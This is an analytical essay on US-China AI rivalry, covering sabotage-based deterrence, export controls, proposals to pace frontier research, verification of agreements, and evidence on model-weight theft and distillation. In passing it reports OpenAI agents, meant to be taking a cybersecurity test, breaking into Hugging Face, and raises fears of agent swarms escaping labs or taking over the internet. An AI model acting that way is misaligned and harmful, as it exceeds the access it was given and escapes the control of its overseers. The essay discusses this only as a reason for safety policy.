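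The argument is sensitive to how dangerous a government thinks the rival's project is. Suppose, hypothetically, that a government believes the project has a 40 percent chance of ending in domination or disaster, and that a cyberattack would halve this risk, a reduction of 20 percentage points. If it considers a major war equally bad, it should attack unless it thinks the attack is more than 20 percent likely to start one. A government that put the original danger at 2 percent would accept only a 1 percent risk of war. MAIM therefore works best between governments that take superintelligence seriously. A leader who thinks superintelligence is science fiction will neither threaten an attack nor expect one.

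Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a ladder of actions that a threatened state could take, from the mildest to the most severe:

1. Spying on the rival's project to learn how far it has got.
2. Covert sabotage that spoils or slows its training.
3. Open cyberattacks on its data centers or the infrastructure they depend on.
4. Physical strikes on the data centers.
5. Threats or attacks against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

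They think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary because the lower rungs would be enough. A commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks's post announcing the proposal, doubted this, arguing that cyberattacks disable things for days or weeks at most. If the commenter is right, a state would have to keep attacking or move to a higher rung.

The proposal includes conditions for keeping the standoff stable. Governments should explain the ladder to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack on a data center for the start of a general war. They should develop cyberattacks that can reliably disable a project, since a government without them might have to choose between tolerating the project and bombing it. They should build large data centers far from cities, much as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

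States also need a way to tell a bid for superintelligence from ordinary AI work. Otherwise every large data center is a potential target, including those that only serve customers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest inspections. AI systems would do some of the checking, to limit how much either side learns about the other's secrets. The three believe that states can reach the standoff by recognizing their situation, without a long treaty negotiation. That seems plausible for the threats, but it is hard to see how inspectors would get into a Chinese or American cluster without some agreement.

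MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. A nuclear power can wait until an enemy has attacked and then retaliate, but a state that relies on MAIM has to act before its rival succeeds, based on intelligence about unfinished software. It may act too late to stop the rival, or it may attack another great power because of a false alarm.

### Sabotage to deter and sabotage to win

Harris and Harris want to sabotage Chinese projects so that the United States can finish first, whereas under MAIM states threaten sabotage so that nobody finishes. The operations might look identical from inside a Chinese data center, but the two policies have nearly opposite requirements.

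To deter China, the United States would have to make the threat known and convince Beijing that restraint would keep its data centers safe. An American government that wanted to win would do better to keep its sabotage secret. It would also have no reason to stop if China held back, because every month of Chinese delay would add to the American lead. Once Chinese officials concluded that attacks would come whatever they did, the threat would no longer deter them.

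The policies also differ over fortification. Harris and Harris want Chinese clusters to be sabotaged and American ones to be able to survive sabotage. That would destroy MAIM, which depends on each side being able to stop the other. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with missile defenses, which could make a first strike look safer, and in 1972 they agreed to limit them. Protection against theft does not cause this problem, because China could still halt an American training run even if it had no hope of copying the weights.

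MAIM would slow the United States as well as China, at least in the pursuit of superintelligence, so it poorly suits anyone whose main goal is a longer American lead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to compete in using AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces, and to cooperate in keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors. But they rule out the final sprint for dominance that Harris and Harris are trying to prepare for.

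### What Jacob Stokes recommended

The most publicized discussion of strikes comes from *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Stokes previously worked on national security in the Obama administration. Some headlines made the report sound like a call for air raids, including the imperative *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins, 2026). *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) had a more accurate headline, but the article described the proposal as a plan to flatten the competition. The Star's headline, *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), was closer to what Stokes wrote.

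Stokes considers the possibility that China makes a surprise breakthrough, perhaps through its strength in robotics, and is about to reach artificial general intelligence before the United States or has just done so. He wants the US government to study in advance whether diplomatic, espionage, cyber or military measures could work in that situation. For military strikes, agencies would have to decide which facilities to attack and with which weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war. The options he wants studied include preventive strikes, carried out before China had the technology. At an event in early September he added that the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and others should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions.

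Stokes considers strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war, a judgment that a French technology site reported in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*. He thinks bombing would cross a line that the two countries have never crossed. Wilkins quotes him as saying that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He also considers stealing the Chinese system legally and morally defensible, given China's own alleged record of theft, but points out that American intelligence agencies have not for decades been organized to collect technological secrets.

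The report's executive summary and nine recommendations never mention strikes. One recommendation is to hold a scenario exercise on when and how the United States should intervene. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a precedent, six runs of an exercise called Two Moonshots. In the scenario, players advised the president after learning that China had begun a $200 billion program to reach artificial general intelligence within 12 months. Exercises like this can cheaply expose practical problems, such as being unable to tell in time that the Chinese program was succeeding.

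The headlines therefore left out the condition under which Stokes would consider strikes and his warning about them. But his defenders would be wrong to play down the proposal. Detailed plans to bomb data centers in China, a nuclear-armed country, would alarm Beijing if it learned of them, and a president who ordered preventive strikes would be acting on a prediction. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called it "the height of recklessness" to strike data centers over how China might later use them.

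Stokes also addresses a different contingency from Harris and Harris, who want to disrupt Chinese projects while the United States is ahead, as part of an effort to keep its lead. Stokes discusses what a country could do when it has fallen behind or is about to.

### Where denial and disruption part

Denial offers little immediate help to a country that has fallen behind. Chips already installed in China keep working despite new export restrictions, which mainly affect the next generation of models and later ones. Sabotage could take effect within days, so a government might rely on export controls for years and still turn to disruption in a crisis.

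Export controls have a much firmer legal basis than military strikes or covert cyber operations. A government has broad authority over what its own companies sell, and it can openly ask its allies to adopt the same rules. China has challenged the American chip controls at the World Trade Organization, but the worst result there would be a trade dispute. A strike on Chinese territory would be a use of force, which the United Nations Charter forbids except in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval. Self-defense would be hard to argue, because an unfinished AI model is difficult to describe as an armed attack. International law is less settled on covert cyber operations, particularly those that corrupt data without injuring anyone, but they would certainly break Chinese law.

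Officials can also reverse denial, which they cannot do with the bombing of a data center. They can grant a license next month that they refused today, so they can offer to relax the controls in return for something they want, including limits on dangerous AI work. This flexibility is a drawback for people who want a durable lead, because a later administration can trade the controls away for something trivial, and it cannot recall chips once companies have sold them. Anthropic lists looser export controls among the mistakes that lead to its bad scenario for 2028.

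Because export controls are public, Chinese companies can look for gaps and stockpile chips before the rules take effect. But Congress and outside researchers can also examine the rules and argue about whether they work. Covert sabotage gives the victim less opportunity to adapt, but fewer people can judge the results. Training runs sometimes fail on their own, so even the agency behind the sabotage might struggle to tell how much delay it had caused. A country using sabotage as a deterrent must also reveal enough to be believed without showing the rival how to defend itself.

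The risk of war is the strongest argument for trying denial before disruption. The United States has restricted chip sales since October 2022, and China has answered with lawsuits, subsidies and restrictions on its own exports of critical minerals. Those responses have been costly, but none was military. Covert sabotage is riskier because the attacker has to guess how the victim will react on discovering it. Stokes may well be right that a cyberattack would not lead to large-scale retaliation, but his estimate does not rest on a comparable case between two nuclear powers with this much at stake.

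Even so, the peaceful record of chip controls may not predict what would happen if they worked much better, since China has so far stayed within about half a year of the frontier. In Anthropic's favorable scenario for 2028, the United States is up to two years ahead and still increasing its lead, with AI systems equal to a country full of geniuses, and Anthropic expects this advantage to deter aggression. The reasoning behind MAIM implies the opposite, that a state has its strongest motive to attack when it sees a rival pulling ahead with such a technology. If that is right, successful denial would make sabotage of American clusters more likely, and the people who most want to withhold chips from China would need well-defended data centers at home.

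## The cases for outrunning the rival and for agreed limits

Guarding clusters and slowing China both take money and talent that the United States could put into AI itself. Some people in government and industry would instead go faster and trust that China won't catch up. Others expect fortified clusters and sabotage to convince each country that the other is preparing to dominate it, so they want Washington and Beijing to agree on limits that both can verify. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a middle course in which the United States would use part of its lead for safety.

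### The argument for speed

President Trump argued for speed on September 13, a day after Amodei called for a slowdown, saying that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks Trump's instinct is right. The administration's main policy document, America's AI Action Plan of July 2025, is subtitled "Winning the Race". It calls for lighter regulation, faster permits for data centers and the export of American chips, models and software as a package. It also calls for agencies to help companies protect their work and to enforce the chip controls better, so official policy puts speed first but does not rely on it alone.

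Secrets age quickly, which is one reason to prefer speed to secrecy. If methods improve about threefold a year, as Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024, a method that a spy copies today will be well behind the frontier in a year. A laboratory that keeps improving its methods replaces its secrets before a thief can get full value from them. Speed is less effective against a thief who comes back every few months, or who steals a model that can do AI research.

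Heavy security also slows research and narrows hiring. MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute, found that in 2022 slightly more of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their undergraduate degrees in China than in the United States. A company that turned away all the Chinese-educated researchers would lose a large part of its talent. Some of them would take what they knew to a Chinese competitor, so strict vetting could itself cause some leaks.

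These are decent arguments against clumsy security, but they leave open what the country would win. Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, takes up this question in *The Race to What?* (2026). He lists a dozen things in which a country can lead, including cyber defense, robotics, manufacturing and the use of AI in institutions, and notes that no country has to lead in all of them. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI in more factories and hospitals.

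### Why use may matter more than the best model

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the most careful argument for focusing on how widely and how well AI is used. His 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* examines general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that eventually change most industries. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, the most glamorous industry of the time, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American industry. The country had trained many ordinary mechanical engineers who could use them. If AI follows this pattern, the number of firms that use it well will matter more than which firm owns the best model.

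Both governments seem to take adoption seriously. The American plan says slow adoption, particularly in large, established organizations, is holding the country back more than any shortage of models. China's "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council published in August 2025, aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

Ding's examples took decades to unfold, and a model that could do AI research by itself might change the balance of power before most firms had learned to use it. But if he is right about AI too, the United States should hurry to put models to use and has less reason to hurry to build the next one. A government could slow frontier research while hospitals and factories adopted existing models. The argument from diffusion (the spread of a technology) therefore gives much weaker support to a race between laboratories than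 supporters of such a race tend to assume.

### Selling chips to keep China dependent

Some supporters of speed would also sell China more chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that the United States wins when the world's developers build on American technology. Developers program Nvidia's chips with Nvidia's own software, so switching to another company's chips takes a lot of work. If Chinese firms cannot buy from Nvidia, they will switch, and Huawei will gain customers and experience and eventually sell its chips abroad. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the idea was to sell China enough that its developers became addicted to American technology, while holding back the best chips.

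The Trump administration has since reopened some sales. In *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, Chris Hyams (2026), a former chief executive of the job site Indeed, sees this as proof of bad faith, reasoning that officials who truly feared China would not be arming it. The argument is a little hasty, because an official who believed that sales keep China dependent on the United States could fear China and still want to sell.

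But China's dependence on American chips gives Washington leverage only if Washington might one day cut off the supply. Beijing knows this, so it has a reason to support Huawei however many chips Nvidia sells. Meanwhile, Chinese developers can train and run models on every chip they buy. Selling chips helps Washington if it slows Huawei more than it speeds up Chinese AI, which is an empirical question. The administration seems undecided. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the administration tightened restrictions on advanced chips just before Trump met Xi Jinping in November.

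### What speed is worth when progress leaks

The Gladstone AI brothers reply that research helps the United States only to the extent that the results stay in the country.

The risk of stolen model weights is a weaker objection to a strategy of spreading AI through the economy than to one of building the best model. A thief who copies the weights doesn't get the chips to run the model for a whole economy or firms that know how to use it, so leaks matter less if those things decide the contest.

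But if leaks make extra speed less useful, American laboratories also lose less by slowing down. Hyams thinks much of the innovation at Chinese firms comes from distilling American models, and concludes that "if we slow down, they are likely to slow down." Hyams may overstate China's reliance on distillation, since Chinese researchers clearly do a great deal of original work. Still, it is inconsistent to claim both that China copies nearly everything and that it would race ahead as soon as American laboratories slowed down.

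### Amodei's proposal to spend the lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason is that AI began to advance drastically faster in about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help build their successors. His second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He worries that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

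He proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check what it does. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

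Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. But current models have worrying faults that researchers can study. He believes that even an extra year or two of alignment work at laboratories before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

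According to Bauschard, Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, since otherwise those projects could pull ahead. That lead is about half a year and Amodei wants a year or two, so the rest of the time has to come from slowing China, by agreement or by denial. This probably explains why his essay, as quoted in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), asks Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". Anthropic had claimed in May that tighter controls could extend the lead to between 12 and 24 months, which is almost exactly the time he wants.

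In November, Amodei (2026) turned the second step into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He says that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. He wants the law to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. He also wants speed limits, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. If China kept going at full speed, a six-month lead would cover two or three such waits. It would cover more if researchers made progress with their older models during the wait, or if slowing American development also slowed China's.

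Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX's xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed the September essay the day it appeared. Huang had publicly opposed slowing down two days earlier, and Parekh sides with him.

Other critics have more doubts about who is proposing the slowdown than about the slowdown itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but asks whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. An industry-wide speed limit does suit whoever is ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts Amodei's argument that the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable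 precautions and has other ways to restrain it. But Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. If he is right, a few 90-day waits would not be enough.

Bauschard accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that it will obey the Chinese state. This seems unfair, because in a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei says Chinese projects will run the risk of misaligned AI, and that China could dominate democracies militarily if it avoided that risk. Bauschard makes a stronger point when he asks how a small lead in models would turn into military domination, which also requires factories, minerals, engineers and trained units.

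### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Avi Parrack of the research organization Forethought tries to quantify the effects of pacing, which means running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. Parrack concludes that the United States can accept slower research because its main advantage is having nine times China's compute, which matters more than a few months' lead in research.

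Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Because extra compute brings diminishing returns, this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast if the two had equally capable models. The American laboratory could match its counterpart's speed with about 29 percent of its compute and put the rest into safety, security and serving customers. If it used twice as much compute for research as the Chinese laboratory, or about 57 percent of its supply, its research would still be roughly 1.4 times as fast on the same assumptions, so its lead would grow.

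America's lead is larger in the compute available for using AI than in total compute. If China has one unit of compute in total and puts half into research, it has half a unit left for running AI in its economy and armed forces. If America has nine units and one of its laboratories matches China's research effort, the country has 8.5 units left, or 17 times as much as China. Even if three American laboratories each matched that effort separately, America would have 15 times as much left.

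Parrack also thinks a steadier pace might not be much slower. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Slower research would also give laboratories time to improve their security. Parrack regards the American lead as illusory without that improvement. This makes pacing more attractive to supporters of fortification, who would otherwise have to build their defenses while what they protect becomes more valuable every month.

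The estimate depends on the chip controls, because a nine-to-one advantage would shrink if China could buy or smuggle enough chips. It also treats all copies of AI systems as equally good. Parrack imagines several American AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker, but nine weaker defenders may not stop one stronger attacker, and a country that paces itself might have the weaker model. I would trust the figures on research speed, which suggest room for a modest slowdown, more than the comparison of how many defenders and attackers each side has.

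### Why both sides might want limits

Pacing still leaves two countries competing, each able to undo the other's restraint. Supporters of agreed limits don't think a lead of any length can solve that problem. A former OpenAI researcher's proposal to "contain and verify" begins with the second country to build a dangerous system. Suppose China had an AI that could disrupt American nuclear command and control, say, once in 50 attempts. The United States would be in great danger even if it had built a better system first. Each country therefore needs the other never to have such a system.

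Each country would therefore have to keep the other below certain capabilities and be confident that the other was not pursuing them in secret. The United States could try to achieve this by building a lead so large that China gave up, but a lead of half a year is far too small. Even if China did give up, American officials would need a way to confirm that it had stopped. The tools for checking a defeated rival would work equally well for checking a treaty, so the two countries could sign one before either had won.

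Fortification and disruption make an agreement both more necessary and harder to reach. When American companies move their clusters into hardened sites, Chinese officials can read it as protection against spies or as preparation for a final sprint that nobody could stop, while sabotage is more clearly hostile. This is known as a security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to feel safe make the other feel less safe. Bauschard cites a March 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy*, that if Beijing believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent.

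Guarding model weights is much less provocative, because it takes nothing from China except the chance to steal them.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and AI came up each time. At the September summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). They also agreed to a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. They agreed on no limits to how capable a model may be or how fast anyone may build one. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the meeting had produced "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Trump intended to leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is".

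A channel of this kind could prevent a disaster, even though it restrains nobody. If agents escaped from an American laboratory and broke into Chinese computers, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Chinese officials might well take it for a deliberate attack. A quick call from Washington would give them another explanation, though they might not believe it.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That would go further than the statement Xi and President Biden made in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI. The account by Xinhua, the Chinese state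 news agency, mentions neither agreement, so both probably fall well short of a detailed text (Xiong, ed., *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

In Xinhua's account, Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence". His administration uses the term for AI in general, and the White House said in September that Xi had agreed to use it too, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump also rejected global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) notes that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open. The two governments are talking far more than they were, but so far neither has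 accepted a limit that would slow its laboratories.

### How China sees it

Chinese officials say they want cooperation on safety. In Shenzhen, Xi called on both countries to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control. He also wants a global framework for governing AI and presents China as a pioneer of open-source models. Chinese companies would gain if the world ran on those models, so this position serves China's interests as well as its stated principles.

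The same officials reacted angrily to Amodei's first essay. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state newspaper Global Times attacked the essay in an editorial. Amodei asks China to coordinate on safety while the United States withholds the chips China would need to catch up. To Beijing, a slowdown on those terms looks like an offer to make second place permanent. Amodei could reply that China would still benefit from avoiding an AI catastrophe, and it would, but Chinese negotiators will presumably also ask for concessions on chips.

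Some of the Chinese concern appears to be more than diplomacy. Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, published an article in September that called for a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, and someone in his position has little reason to try to please foreign advocates of safety. But Hyams notes that Chen presented AI as a threat to party rule, and a government can reduce that threat by censoring chatbots without slowing work on more powerful systems.

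Chinese experts have sometimes gone further than their government. In a commentary on the May summit in Beijing, Fudan University (2026) judged the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising" and thought the meeting had moved the subject into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue. At a 2024 meeting in Venice, Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, joined Western researchers including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in calling for research into ways of verifying claims about AI safety, which they considered a necessary part of any serious agreement.

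### The problem of verification

Gladstone AI objects that the tools for verifying an agreement are years away and that the two countries don't trust each other enough to do without them. The objection is strong, because inspectors can count missiles, but from outside the building a forbidden training run looks much like a permitted one. A limit on the size of clusters would be easier to check, since their power use and heat are hard to hide, but it would weaken every year as methods improved. At Aschenbrenner's rate of threefold improvement a year, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years. American prosecutors have described one smuggling scheme that involved several times that many chips.

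Lack of trust is the weaker half of the objection to agreed limits. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missiles in 1972 without trusting each other, and relied on their own satellites to catch cheating. They needed a reason to want the limits and a fair chance of noticing a violation.

The lack of verification tools is also a weaker objection than it seems, because every serious plan depends on something that doesn't exist yet. Secure data centers also take years to build, and Harris and Harris want to start on them immediately. The same reasoning supports starting on verification now. Some early steps need no treaty. If American companies let evaluators watch their training runs from inside, as Amodei proposes, the evaluators will learn what an inspector has to see and how a company might fool one. In the meantime, the two governments can agree on measures that need little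 checking, such as reporting incidents.

None of this would produce a verified cap within a year or two, so forecasters who expect automated AI researchers by then have good reason to treat a treaty as a poor substitute for security. But building the security first could make a later treaty harder to verify, because inspectors would need to enter clusters and examine training runs, which guards at a fortified site try to prevent. A government that wants to keep both options open should plan for inspectors while engineers are still designing the building.

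## How much of a lead is lost when secrets leak

The case for putting the security of American clusters first assumes that much of what American laboratories achieve soon reaches China. The strength of the evidence depends on what China is said to be taking. Nobody has publicly confirmed that a foreign state has stolen a frontier model's weights. A jury has convicted one engineer of stealing an AI company's technical secrets to use in China. Distillation is much better documented, and three US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of it, but researchers disagree about how much those companies gained.

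### Weights

The International AI Safety Report, written by an expert panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none seems to have come to light since. The nearest cases are leaks. In 2023 someone posted Meta's first Llama model online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral said that a customer's employee had leaked one of its older models. Both companies had already given the files to outsiders, so better protection of the training cluster would not have prevented the leaks.

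Employees at AI laboratories, by contrast, told Harris and Harris that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. The lack of public cases doesn't refute them. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. A company that does notice may keep quiet to avoid alarming investors and customers, and a government that learns of the theft through its own spies will usually keep quiet to protect them. Espionage can stay hidden for decades. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the design of the American atomic bomb in 1945 and confessed only in 1950. The public did not learn about Theodore Hall, who also spied at Los Alamos, until the 1990s.

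Silence does count for something, though, and it counts more against frequent theft than against a single one. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that China has or has not stolen one frontier model, and that any theft had a one in five chance of becoming public by now. Hearing nothing should lower their estimate only from 50 percent to about 44 percent. If the claim is that China has stolen five models, the chance that all five stayed hidden is about a third, and the estimate should fall to 25 percent. (This treats the five as independent. If every company covers up thefts for the same reasons, silence is weaker evidence.)

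It seems unlikely that Chinese developers have routinely had stolen American weights to work with. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports that when Anthropic released a new model during a distillation campaign by the Chinese developer MiniMax, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A company that had the weights would have little reason to go to such trouble to collect the model's outputs. Spies might have stolen the weights for the Chinese state without sharing them with MiniMax, but in that case the theft did little for MiniMax's models.

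### Methods and departing staff

The best documented theft of AI secrets for China was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Starting in May 2022, Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal account while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies, one of which Ding was founding. Google worked out what had happened only at the end of 2023. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions Ding's 2024 indictment. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

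The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work as one machine. This knowledge is valuable to anyone building a training cluster, and an insider collected it for about a year at one of the world's most technically capable companies. No public evidence shows that it helped a Chinese developer train a better model. The case supports the claim that insiders can take algorithmic insights unnoticed, but it doesn't show how much those insights are worth.

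A rival can also learn a good deal without stealing anything. Every released product shows rivals that something works, and so where to look, however well the company guards its code. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. And after OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers produced reasoning models within months, some with several times less compute.

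If followers could easily learn from the leader, they could skip most of their own experiments. Epoch AI tested this with the financial accounts that MiniMax and Zhipu published before they went public. Both companies, like OpenAI, used most of their research compute for work other than final training runs. MiniMax used a larger share for final runs than OpenAI did, as a company that copies would be expected to, but Zhipu did not. Three companies are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that Chinese developers still have to work out a lot for themselves, whatever they learn from American ones.

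People who change jobs carry insights in both directions between American and Chinese laboratories. Epoch AI puts the pay of junior researchers at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and notes that most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay. American companies also read the papers that Chinese laboratories publish. Epoch AI therefore doubts that the exchange of ideas helps the followers much more than the leaders. That may be true of ideas already in circulation, but security is meant to protect the secrets that the leaders don't publish.

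### What Washington alleges about distillation

In early 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. In April the White House accused entities "principally based in China" of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

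The most detailed official account came in September from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies name six companies: the three that Anthropic accused, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Zhipu. They say the companies have extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also link particular models, alleging, for example, that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The agencies conclude that distillation is the "critical core" of how the six develop AI.

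The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The first 16 million exchanges show that Chinese companies wanted the data badly, but the volume of data a company collects is a poor measure of how much its model improved. Some of the agencies' details are also hard to accept. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025 and both American models were released in the second half of that year. DeepSeek did release later versions of V3, so the agencies may have merged several campaigns into one. Their general finding is still more trustworthy than their account of who copied what for which model.

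In November the House Committee on Homeland Security and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party went further and found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Their seven-month investigation looked mainly at why American businesses use Chinese models. The committees requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, held classified briefings and met AI developers. On distillation they relied heavily on federal investigations, including the September advisory, so their report does not independently confirm the advisory. The classified briefings may have contained better evidence, but outsiders can't judge that.

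A blanket denial by China isn't credible either. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* examines Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 that describe deliberate efforts to distill the reasoning of frontier models. Some of the research is about avoiding detection, and many of the researchers have ties to the Chinese armed forces, the defense industry or the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Wang Xiang, a Fudan University researcher quoted by CNAS, said Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts".

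### What distillation is worth

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimates how much the campaigns that Anthropic described could have helped. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, for a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens. By comparison, the Allen Institute used about 20 billion tokens of such examples to fine-tune its Olmo 3 model, and CNAS cites an estimate of 6.4 billion for DeepSeek's R1. Lambert thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model in the later stages of training, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect.

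Even for the heavier users, Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial, or that anyone could easily express its effect in months. Training on a better model's outputs sometimes makes a model worse, for reasons researchers don't fully understand, so using those outputs well takes research of its own. The best models also depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts difficult problems many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. The model has to make these attempts itself, which takes most of the compute. A researcher at the AI company Zyphra agrees in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that distilled data mostly gives a model its starting point and that the large gains come afterwards.

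Distillation can also help with reinforcement learning by having an American model grade the student model's attempts. CNAS points out that a capable grader matters more as the tasks get harder. Judging whether a model has correctly rewritten an entire program in another language is much harder than checking a sum. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude partly as a grader.

Epoch AI is more impressed by distillation than Lambert is. Its evidence includes DeepSeek's own experiments in distilling R1 into smaller models:

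| Model | MATH (competition problems) | AIME (harder competition problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student with 7 billion parameters | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion parameters | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest distilled model keeps most of its teacher's score on easier mathematics but loses most of it on harder problems, so a distilled model can look nearly as good as its teacher if the test is easy enough. Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation lets a developer reach a given level across a broad range of abilities with several times less compute. That would considerably narrow a tenfold gap in compute but not close it.

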